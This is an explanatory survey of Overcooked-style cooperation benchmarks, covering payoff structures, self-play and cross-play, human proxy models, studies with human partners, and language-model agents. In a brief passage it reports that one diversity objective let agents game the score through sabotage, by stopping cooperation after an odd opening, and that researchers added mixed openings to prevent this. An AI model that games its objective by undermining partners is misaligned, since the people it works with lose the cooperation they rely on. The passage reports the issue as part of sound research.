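# Overcooked-style collaboration benchmarks for AI agents, and how crafting and construction tasks differ from them

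## What these benchmarks test and the terms they use

Overcooked-style benchmarks are small cooperative cooking games that test whether AI agents (programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it) can work with a partner. The name comes from *Overcooked*, a 2016 video game in which players run a kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version, now called Overcooked-AI, in which two players share a kitchen and a score. It became a standard test of how well agents coordinate with each other and with people. Later benchmarks hide information from one player, let the players talk, or move the tasks to Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials, crafting tools and building.

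Doing one's own task, choosing a division of work and adjusting to what the partner does are separate abilities, and two excellent cooks can be bad at the last two. For example, two cooks might share a kitchen too narrow for them to pass each other. A soup is ready, one clean plate remains, and both cooks reach for it. Both know how to plate and serve a soup, but they have divided the work badly, since one of them should have been filling the other pot. One cook can still adjust by noticing that the other got there first, leaving the plate and stepping out of the way.

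*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes similar distinctions in its own kitchen game. Two people making a salad can chop the tomato and the lettuce in parallel. If only one of them can reach the tomatoes and only the other can use the knife, they have to work on the tomato together. In either case they must keep out of each other's way. The results give some idea of how much the choice of sub-task matters. A program that always took the sub-task it could finish fastest, ignoring its partner, completed 57% of the sub-tasks when it played with a copy of itself, and used 71 of the 100 allowed time steps on average. A program that inferred its partner's current sub-task from the partner's movements, and chose its own accordingly, completed 98% in about 35 steps.

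Language models show a similar gap between solo and joint performance. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Tim Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes. Models that solved the mazes well alone did reliably worse when paired with an identical copy, so a weaker partner cannot explain the drop.

### Shared, opposed and mixed payoffs

The two cooks collide over the plate even though neither gains from it. They are playing a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. Suppose a soup still needs one onion and one plate, and serving it earns each cook 20 points. In the table below and the two after it, the first number in each cell is the reward for the player named on the left.

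| | Second cook fetches the plate | Second cook fetches the onion |
|---|---|---|
| **First cook fetches the plate** | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| **First cook fetches the onion** | 20, 20 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes tie for the highest payoff, so the payoffs give the cooks no reason to prefer either one. The cooks can therefore fail to coordinate and get nothing, even though they share the same goal.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which hand it is in.

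| | Coin in the left hand | Coin in the right hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Guess left** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Guess right** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a social dilemma, which lies between the two, each player can gain by taking more, but all lose if everyone does. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

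| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Leibo and colleagues define social dilemmas using four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector and T for defecting against a cooperator. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In longer games, such as the shared fishery in the benchmark GovSim, cooperating and defecting describe a whole way of playing rather than a single move, and are usually a matter of degree.

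An agent that assumes everyone plays perfectly does no worse than it planned for when an opponent errs, but it can do much worse when a teammate errs. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which an AI moves first and a human second. In the zero-sum game, the AI picks the branch where the human's best reply would leave the AI with 3 points, but the human errs and the AI gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the AI picks the branch where the human's best reply would give both players 8 points, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

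In a kitchen version of the problem, the human stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the team would do best if the human turned back for the onion and the AI carried the soup, but the human will probably pick up a plate. An AI that assumes the human will act optimally also goes for a plate, so nobody adds the onion.

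Another drawback of a shared reward is that the team receives a single number, so when one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, the reward does not distinguish their contributions. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) raise this as a problem for learning in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*. It is just as much a problem for anyone using a benchmark score to measure coordination.

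### The formal model

Researchers usually describe common-payoff games like these as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. The state of the game includes where the cooks stand, what they hold and what is in the pots. Each agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the state. The process is "decentralised" because each agent chooses its actions based only on what it has itself seen and done so far. The agents' combined actions, perhaps with an element of chance, produce the next state and a reward that all agents share. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

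In notation, the game is a tuple (n, S, A, T, Ω, O, R, γ). There are n agents, S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each observation. R is the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agent i follows a policy πᵢ, a rule that assigns a probability to each action given the agent's history. For two agents, the quantity to maximise is the expected total reward:

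J(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

There is one R for the whole team. In a social dilemma each agent i would have an Rᵢ of its own.

In the original Overcooked-AI, both players see the entire kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) note in *OvercookedV2* that even under partial observability, where the game hides some information from players, a team can play optimally by following a fixed list of moves and ignoring its observations if the starting position and the rules involve no randomness. Communication is useful only if the game has both randomness and facts that a player cannot work out without the partner.

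### Self-play, cross-play and conventions

The agents in the early kitchen studies mostly learned their policies through reinforcement learning, in which the program plays for rewards and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Each agent needs a partner to play the other cook during training. The easiest option is self-play, in which the algorithm trains both players together and searches for the pair of policies with the highest J.

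Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain why it succeeds in such games but can fail in cooperative ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, all optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent, so it doesn't matter which one a program learns. In a cooperative game where robots must swerve to avoid each other, each training run settles at random on left or right. Either choice works perfectly within a run, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

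Swerving left is a convention, an arbitrary way of doing or signalling something that works only if both partners use it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, they match one time in ten. If a match on one lever is instead worth only 0.9 points, a pair trained together through self-play never settles on that lever, because a match on any of the other nine is worth more. Two strangers should both choose it, because it is the only lever they can single out. They then earn 0.9 points for certain, compared with an average of 0.11 from guessing among the other nine.

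Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for the general task of working well with a new partner without practising together first. Their version is narrower than the phrase suggests, because it assumes that the designers of both agents have agreed on a training method, though not on the resulting behaviour. Many Overcooked-style studies also use the term for play with people, who have made no such agreement.

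The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Let A and B be two such runs, each of which has produced a policy for seat 1 and a policy for seat 2. Their cross-play score averages over who sits where:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

The self-play/cross-play gap is the average score of runs paired with themselves minus the average score of runs paired with one another. For self-play agents in the second lever game, it is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

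Agents from separate runs of one program are only modestly unfamiliar to each other, whereas in real use the two agents would come from different engineers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by training 176 policies with 22 variants of the code for one algorithm. They kept the 11 variants whose policies played competently with themselves. Cross-play averaged 4.89 points within a variant and 4.85 between variants, which is no meaningful difference. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one algorithm in one game and no human partners.

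How to interpret a gap is less settled. Gessler and colleagues list three sources: the players' conventions may clash, training may have gone badly in some runs, or a partner with slightly different timing may lead an agent into situations it never met in training, where it fails even though the players didn't need to agree on anything. Only the first involves a convention, so Fukushima and Puphal (2026) claim too much when they write, in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed. They do note that the drop doesn't show what the convention was or where the players used it.

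Fukushima and Puphal have a more direct measure for the card game Hanabi, in which players see every hand except their own and give each other hints. They compute how often a play should fail if hints carried only their literal content. Human plays failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. The method requires hints with an exact literal meaning, so it can't be applied to actions such as leaving an onion on a counter.

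### Language-model agents

A policy trained by reinforcement learning works for one game, and sometimes only one map. Carroll and colleagues, for example, trained separate agents for each of their five kitchens. A large language model can play without practice by reading a description of the rules and the current state, then choosing the next action or message. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text agents, which consult the model at every move, from code agents, for which the model writes a program to play the whole game. Playing the game doesn't change the model's parameters in either case, so "self-play" has a different meaning than it does in reinforcement learning. For a text agent, it means that the same model with the same prompt plays in both seats, without joint training.

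Unlike the levers, words can suggest a convention to these agents, but two models can take opposite suggestions from the same label. In one of the games that Hayler and colleagues used, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Agents that haven't played together should remove the wall, because Bob can then guess correctly and the pair is certain to net 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning as Alice was that neither meaning of the light had an inherent advantage, but it used "on" for the cat because that was the usual mapping. GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated "on" as the natural signal for the dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5 points.

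More capable models did not reliably do better. The small model Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than GPT-5.2. Several models also behaved differently when the rules were reworded without changing the payoffs, for example by translating them into German. Some code agents matched animals to signals in alphabetical order, which reverses the matching in German because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). When the prompt told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of about 75%, apparently because it assumed a copy would share its idea of the natural signal. The models did not consistently treat the same signal as the natural one, and coordination got worse.

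### How the benchmarks differ

Two benchmarks can look alike on screen and test different things. What they test depends largely on whether an agent's partner is a copy of itself, an agent from another training run, a proxy human (a model trained to imitate recorded human play) or a person. A benchmark may also have no independent partner. In the cooking game from *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), one model decides for both cooks, which is known as joint control. Jiao and colleagues therefore describe the game as a test of coordination under a shared score that doesn't require inferring what an independently controlled partner will do.

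What each agent knows and whether the agents can talk also matter. If only one player can see the recipe and the other has to cook it, information is asymmetric and some signal must pass between them. If both can see everything, a chat channel may add little.

Tasks also differ in whether one agent could complete them alone. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) formally analyse tasks that no single agent can complete, and prove that identifying them is computationally intractable in general. Kitchen designers avoid this problem by separating the cooks with a counter that neither can cross, so that one has the ingredients and the other has the pot. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who is Helping Whom?* that without such a barrier, one player can make every soup while the other stands idle, so a useless agent gets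 a good score when a person makes up for it.

The skills a benchmark tests depend on how much a single action covers. In Overcooked-AI, an action is a single step or a single use of an object, so two cooks can block each other in a corridor. In DuoCook, the model names an operation and a target square, the game engine handles the movement, and the clock stops until the model responds. DuoCook therefore requires little split-second adjustment.

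Most cooking games award points for deliveries. Biswas and colleagues add a process metric, which measures how the players worked together. It counts the cases where one player's action creates the condition for the other's, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. This counts only if the onion ends up in a soup and the cooks have not just passed it back and forth. In the study's tests with human partners, a high task score did not reliably go with a high count.

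Overcooked-AI, OvercookedV2, Collab-Overcooked and DuoCook are cooking games. In CerealBar, a leader writes instructions to a follower, and in GovSim, several agents share a resource that they can exhaust. MineCollab and other Minecraft benchmarks add crafting and construction, and their agents act through language.

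## Overcooked-AI and its first test with human partners

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI because they thought the designers of existing environments had not tried to make coordination difficult. Their game keeps very little of the original, and its only objects are onions, plates and soups. Both players act simultaneously at each timestep, and each has six possible actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the square in front of the player. For example, a player can pick up an onion at an onion dispenser or put down whatever they are holding on an empty counter.

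To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, one at a time, and wait 20 timesteps for it to cook. One of them then brings a plate, puts the soup on it and carries it to the serving point. The dispensers never run out. Each soup earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work, and nothing else adds to the score, so 200 points means ten soups. A kitchen with one pot can never reach 20 soups in a game, because cooking alone would take all 400 timesteps, and walking and loading keep real scores well below that.

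Later versions of the game differ. HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI* code page describes soups with up to three ingredients, and *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses tomatoes instead of onions. Small rule changes can affect how hard the game is to learn. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), the version current in January 2024 lets a player start cooking before all the ingredients are in the pot, which produces a worthless soup. Earlier versions prevented this mistake and were much easier for programs to learn. It is often hard to tell which version a study used, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

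### The five kitchens

Most of the five layouts test either movement (keeping out of each other's way) or strategy (dividing the work well). Cramped Room is a small open kitchen with one pot and one serving point, where the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop with the onions, plates and serving point in one corner and two pots in the opposite corner. The players can't pass each other, so they must both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. The two directions work equally well, so the choice is a convention, like swerving left or right.

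Counter Circuit is a longer loop, with the onions, plates, pots and serving point each on a different side. Each player can make soups alone by walking around the loop. Passing onions across the middle counter is quicker, but Carroll and colleagues call this strategy non-obvious, and it works only if the other player collects the onions.

In the remaining two layouts, the players have separate areas and cannot collide. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots that both players can reach, and each player has onions, plates and a serving point, so either could run the kitchen alone. One player's onions are close to the pots but the serving point is far away, while the other player has the reverse. The pair does best if the first player mostly loads the pots and the second mostly serves.

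Forced Coordination is the only one of the five layouts that requires collaboration. One player has the onions and plates, the other has the pots and the serving point, and the onions and plates have to be passed across a counter between them. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* explains that this makes the layout hard to learn by trial and error. The player with the onions earns nothing by passing them until the other player knows what to do with them, and the other player can't learn that until some onions arrive, which rarely happens while both are acting at random.

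The earlier example of the human and the AI both going for a plate comes from Asymmetric Advantages, where the human is the player with onions close to the pots. The AI can fail this way even if it replans after every move. When the human steps towards a plate, the AI replans from the new positions, but it still predicts that the human will turn round for the onion, so it keeps going for a plate too. By the time both hold a plate, the other pot's 20 timesteps of cooking haven't begun. An AI that had correctly predicted the human's move could have fetched the onion itself, which would have been slower than the ideal plan but better than what happened.

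### Imitating people

To train an agent that predicts people better, Carroll and colleagues needed a simulated human partner that could play for millions of timesteps. They built one from recordings of people they paid to play in pairs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After discarding incomplete and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 timesteps long. They then used behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a classification problem. The model receives a description of the current state, such as the distance to the nearest onion and whether a soup is ready, and learns to predict which of the six actions the person took.

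For each layout, the team split the games at random into two groups and trained a model on each. One model served as a training partner for an agent. The team held back the other, the proxy human, as the partner for the final test so that agents could not learn its habits during training. The one exception, described below, was an agent deliberately trained with the proxy human. Each model learned from only about six to eight games. The team trained several versions and picked the final ones by hand so that the proxy human scored slightly higher than the training partner.

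Both models tended to get stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over. The researchers added a rule that made a model take a random action after three timesteps in the same position, and saw no other significant effect on its behaviour. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* later reported that 58% of the recorded human actions are "do nothing", perhaps because the game ran too fast for people to react. A model that imitates these players faithfully stands still most of the time, which may be why the models got stuck. Some later researchers stopped the model from choosing "do nothing", so two studies that report results "with the human proxy" may have used rather different partners.

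### The agents and their scores

The agents that used no human data relied on self-play, population-based training or planning. Population-based training keeps a small group of agents, here three, that train with one another, and repeatedly replaces the worst with a copy of the best whose training settings have been slightly changed. The planning agents did no learning. They computed a near-optimal plan for both players, took the first step of their own part, checked what their partner did and planned again, as in the onion example.

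The researchers compared these with an agent that learned by playing with the human model, a planner that used the human model to predict its partner's actions, and the human model itself, used as an agent. On most layouts, an agent that trained with the human model from the start unexpectedly never learned to cook well, and let its already competent partner earn the points. The researchers therefore began training with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the human model. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score without the other.

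Finally, they trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy human itself. It shows roughly how much a learning agent can achieve with that partner.

The agents from self-play and population-based training did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even the simple imitation model. The agent that had trained with the human model did much better and came closer to the gold standard. Carroll and colleagues published these scores as bar charts, but *Cooperative AI for Overcooked* (Nestorov, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives numbers from a rerun on two of the layouts. The table shows points per game, with the equivalent in soups in brackets.

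| Pair | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from population-based training, with each other | 180 (9.0) | 170 (8.5) |
| Agent from population-based training, with proxy human | 65 (3.3) | 70 (3.5) |
| Self-play agent, with proxy human | 68 (3.4) | 57 (2.9) |
| Imitation model, with proxy human | 127 (6.4) | 59 (3.0) |
| Agent trained with human model, with proxy human | 119 (6.0) | 143 (7.2) |

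When paired with the proxy human, the agent from population-based training delivered less than half as many soups. Learning from human data clearly helped in both kitchens. Training with the human model recovered most of the loss in Coordination Ring, where imitation alone achieved little. In Asymmetric Advantages, however, the imitation model did slightly better than the agent trained with it.

Carroll and colleagues watched the games and offer explanations that they label as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person decided to fill the bottom one, the agent waited for someone to serve the soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected all traffic on a stretch to go one way. People had no such preference, so the agent and the person collided until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model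 was more flexible. When carrying a plate to a finished soup, it took the shorter path even if a person was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to follow the person's choice of direction.

Not all of the lost soups are the agent's fault, since the proxy human is also a worse cook than the agent's usual partner. The gold standard helps to separate the two causes:

self-play score − score with proxy = (self-play score − gold standard) + (gold standard − score with proxy)

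The difference between self-play and the gold standard comes mainly from the proxy human's own slowness and mistakes. The difference between the gold standard and the agent's score is how much more a better-prepared agent could have scored with the same partner. This second difference was large for the agents that had never seen human play. The split is approximate because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy. In one of the two seats in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the proxy human outscored two self-play agents, apparently because the human's role in that kitchen is hard to learn.

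### Where the proxy human is weak

When paired with themselves, most imitation models scored about as well as an average person on the first three layouts, but they did significantly worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) gives scores on all five layouts for a later agent designed to work with unfamiliar partners. The table compares these scores with the cut-off that Carroll and colleagues used to discard very poor human games, divided by three to match the shorter test games.

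| Layout | Cut-off for human pairs | Later agent with proxy human |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 73 | 146 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 93 | 149 |
| Coordination Ring | 50 | 129 |
| Forced Coordination | 53 | 46 |
| Counter Circuit | 60 | 82 |

In Forced Coordination, the later agent and the proxy human together served fewer soups than the worst human pairs the 2019 team kept. This may be partly because the layout is hard for the agent too. But each player does a job the other cannot take over, so a weak partner limits the score however well the agent plays. A low score on this layout is therefore poor evidence that an agent coordinates badly with people.

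The same cut-off is meant to be roughly what one person could score alone, although nobody can score alone in Forced Coordination. In Nestorov's rerun, the two agents trained without human data scored 65 and 68 with the proxy human in Asymmetric Advantages, well below the cut-off of 93. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person playing alone might have served more soups than either pair.

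Testing with the proxy human probably also favours the agent that trained with the human model. The two models imitate people from the same pool, learn from the same description of the game and use the same rule for getting unstuck. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the human model is very likely closer to the proxy than to a real person, so they also tested the agents with people.

### The study with people

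The study had 60 participants, again recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each participant played with only one kind of agent (trained by self-play, by population-based training or with the human model), so about 20 people played with each kind. Everyone played one game on each of the five layouts, in the same order.

The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two agents on three layouts and about the same as the better of them on the remaining two. Over all the games, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the agent from population-based training (p < .01). It did best in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two seats in Asymmetric Advantages, where it and its human partner also outscored pairs of people. In the other seat, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner. Its advantage was also weaker in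 Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the human models were poor and the agent had therefore trained for a partner unlike the people it met.

The advantage was smaller overall than in simulation. The researchers guess that this is because people, unlike the proxy human, adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried a finished soup to the serving point by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way, so people could learn the route and keep clear of it. Such learning helps most with rigid agents, so a test with the proxy human exaggerates how badly self-play agents do with people. The learning also means that some of the coordination in the human games came from the person alone.

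The statistical result depends partly on which games are counted. The researchers excluded 41 of about 300 games. Some were incomplete or had an inactive player, but in many the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would make it fail. The exclusions are reasonable in a study of cooperation, and they were spread fairly evenly across the three agents. With those games included, however, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = .06).

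NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviewers' comments. One reviewer wanted larger studies with more varied environments and pointed out that the error bars were clearly separated on only two layouts. Another noted that participants seemed to play the layouts in a fixed order, so they may have been more skilled by the later ones. This makes it risky to compare human performance between layouts, but it matters less for comparing agents, because every group had the same order. After the human study, the researchers improved their training settings and updated only the simulations, so the agents participants played with differed slightly from those that produced the published simulation scores.

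### What the score combines

Carroll and colleagues used total reward as a stand-in for the ability to coordinate, because a team needs good coordination to score highly. This is true of very high scores, but a low score can have several causes. In the planning experiments, which were feasible on only two layouts, two copies of the planner did better together than two self-play agents, but the planner did far worse with the proxy human. Much of the drop seems to have come from timing, because the planner modeled its partner as moving without delay and people are much slower. Its plan may have divided the work sensibly even though the pair delivered fewer soups.

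The planner that used the human model failed for a different reason. To keep the computation manageable, both players always chose their most likely action. If the planner's prediction of the proxy human was slightly wrong, the pair could get stuck in a loop until the game ended and earn little or no reward. The planner performed well when given an exact model of the proxy human, so its poor score reflects fragility to small prediction errors and is weak evidence about whether it could coordinate sensibly in a shared kitchen.

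The starting position also affects an agent's score. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, the older agents, paired with the same proxy human, scored about a third as much from the left side of Asymmetric Advantages as from the right. Averaging over both sides hides that an agent has learned only one of the two jobs.

The game also doesn't test whether an agent can learn what its partner wants, which is a large part of being helpful, because the agent already knows the goal. Rohin Shah, one of the study's co-authors, explains in *Human-AI Collaboration* that the team deliberately assumed this problem was solved because it is hard to study together with learning to coordinate. Real players can have preferences that the score doesn't reflect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version with both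 onions and tomatoes in which a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup. The AI partner adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

### The questions it left open

The agents in the 2019 study were small neural networks, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The study was influential because of the problem it posed and the software released with it. Shah writes that the team spent a lot of time making the code easy to use because it hoped other machine-learning researchers would work on coordination with people, though he would not have been surprised if they used it for something else. Scopus, a citation index, lists more than 300 works citing Carroll and colleagues. Researchers still use the five kitchens, for example in *MARS-RA* (2026) and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), even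 though Gessler and colleagues have since found that most of them pose little coordination difficulty.

The study left open whether an agent could learn to work in kitchens it had never seen. Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play might do better if one agent had to handle many layouts, because it would then need more general ways of coordinating. Bulling and colleagues (2025) later built the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge to test agents with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens.

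The other open question is whether training with the human model helped because the model resembled people, or only because it behaved more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposed the agent to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely. They argued that population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet those agents had the same trouble with the proxy human, and so did the planner, which can work out a plan from any situation. But a population of three agents trained together offers little variety, and the planner had trouble largely because it expected too much of its partner. The researchers accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, in which case an agent could learn to work with people without any human data.

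## Playing Overcooked with unfamiliar partners

After 2019, many researchers tried to do without human data by training an agent with a wider range of artificial partners. The choice of test partner can reverse the ranking of two such agents. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) compared a self-play agent with one that had learned eight different ways of playing. In Counter Circuit, the self-play agent and its copy averaged 5.72 soups per game, while the other agent and its copy averaged 3.83. With a partner from population-based training that neither had met, the self-play agent averaged 0.33 soups and the other 1.19.

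A high score with a copy of itself shows that an agent can cook and that two players with identical habits can share the kitchen. A separately trained agent may have different habits, but it has usually learned from the same reward, so it rarely has the odd preferences that people have. A proxy human moves more like a person but can't learn to work around a rigid agent as a real person can. Language models may need several seconds to choose a move, and some can talk to their partner.

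### Training with a varied pool of partners

Fictitious co-play, the method from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, became the starting point for much of this work. Researchers first train several pairs of agents separately by self-play, so that different pairs may settle on different conventions. They keep the finished agents and two earlier saved versions of each, which stand in for less skilled partners. They then stop all learning in this pool and train a new agent, pairing it with a random member of the pool in each game.

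The new agent should become a best response to the pool, meaning the policy with the highest average score across its members. If P is the pool, this is the policy π that maximises

(1/|P|) Σ J(π, ρ), summed over every partner ρ in P.

The agent is not told which partner it has. It does best if its policy takes earlier moves in the game into account, because they reveal the partner's habits.

All the partners in such a pool have learned to maximise the game's score. This explains the spoiled tomato soup mentioned earlier, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. In that paper's Distant Tomato kitchen, agents can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Onion soup is quicker to make, so every agent in the fictitious co-play pool learned to make only that, and the final agent never trained with a partner that used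 tomatoes.

The proposed remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives some of the training partners a reward of their own:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ counts an event, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each w is a random weight. A partner with a large weight for tomatoes learns to fetch them even when onions would be quicker, while the player it trains with still tries to maximise the real score. The researchers trained 36 such partners, kept the 18 whose event counts differed most and added 18 that played for the real score. They also proved that every fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium for some hidden reward. This result doesn't cover people who change how they play in response to the agent, and a designer still has to choose which events to count.

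The benefit depended heavily on the test partner. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the hidden-utility agent scored 278 in Distant Tomato and the fictitious co-play agent scored 16. This test favors the hidden-utility agent because its training covers this kind of preference, although the researchers made sure that no script matched a partner in the training pool. With the proxy human in Coordination Ring, the two agents scored about the same (160 and 161). The proxy human exists only for onion kitchens, so it could not have revealed the problem with tomatoes.

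Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, in five groups with one kitchen each. They first experimented freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as many points as possible. The researchers gave human feedback more weight than points, because a person with strong preferences may score poorly even with a helpful agent. The volunteers clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent. In the scored Distant Tomato games, it correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times on average, which no other agent ever did. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, however, people scored about the same with every agent.

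The quality of the training sometimes mattered more than the choice of partners. In one player position on the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the best published score with the proxy human had been 141. The researchers' own version of fictitious co-play scored 283, and hidden-utility self-play raised this only to 300.

### Partners that are hard to play with

Sarkar and colleagues wanted to know when a new training partner is different enough to be worth adding to the pool. If two cooks take different routes but never get in each other's way, a program that compares their moves will rate them as different, even though anyone who can play with one can play with the other. So they built their pool from conventions that fail when combined. They trained eight, one at a time, so that each scored well when paired with itself and badly when paired with the most compatible earlier one.

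On its own, this goal rewards sabotage. An agent can put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game and stop cooperating if its partner doesn't pick it up. The pair then scores badly even if their ways of cooking are compatible. To prevent this, the researchers added games that begin with a random mixture of moves from both conventions and switch without warning to self-play. An agent that stops cooperating after an odd opening now loses points in these games. For convention n, the training maximises

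J(πₙ, πₙ) − αJ(πₙ, π*) + βJ_M(πₙ, π*)

where π* is the most compatible earlier convention, J_M is the score after a mixed opening, and α and β are weights. A final agent then learned to imitate all eight conventions while also playing well with its own copy.

The researchers tested this agent and three others with 25 paid online participants. Each participant played two 40-second games with each agent in Cramped Room and then two more in Coordination Ring. The table shows soups per game in Coordination Ring.

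| Agent | With its own copy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.47 | 2.08 |
| Trained on partners with different moves | 1.90 | 2.24 |
| Trained on incompatible conventions, no mixed openings | 3.06 | 2.48 |
| Trained on incompatible conventions, with mixed openings | 5.36 | 3.68 |

People are slower than agents, so the order within each column is more informative than the difference between the columns. The self-play agent came second when paired with a copy of itself but last with people. The agent with mixed openings came first in both columns, and its lead over each of the other agents when playing with people was significant (p < .001).

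The agent also did better than an expert human partner, with whom people averaged 3.25 soups (p = .045). This is weak evidence that the agent is a better partner than a skilled person, because the comparison used only one expert, who played in person with eight other participants. Those eight had already practised with all the agents, which should, if anything, have helped the expert.

When the researchers matched the participants' games to the eight conventions, 20 of the 25 people most often played like the first one, which came from ordinary self-play. Yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. No participant kept to one convention throughout, so the wider training probably helped most when people departed from their usual pattern. The agent has no memory of earlier moves, and one participant complained that it sometimes broke the flow of the game.

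Like the agents in the 2019 study, these agents from 2021 to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest.

### Language models in the kitchen

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the five original Overcooked layouts and three other cooperative games, including Hanabi. In Overcooked, the model chose whole actions, such as picking up an onion, and a program worked out the individual steps. Paired with a copy of itself, GPT-4-turbo scored 260 in Asymmetric Advantages, compared with 167 for an agent trained on the game through self-play. In Coordination Ring, GPT-4-turbo scored 140 and the trained agent scored 191.

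With the proxy human, GPT-4-turbo scored 180 and 200 in the two seats of Asymmetric Advantages, and 160 and 140 in Coordination Ring. The model seems to depend much less on a familiar partner than self-play agents do. But the researchers played only one game from each seat, and delivering one more soup adds 20 points.

They also wrote 198 multiple-choice questions about 66 situations from the four games. For each situation, they asked about the facts of the environment, the partner's intentions or needs, and the best next action. GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the questions about the environment correctly, but no model reached 40% on the best next action.

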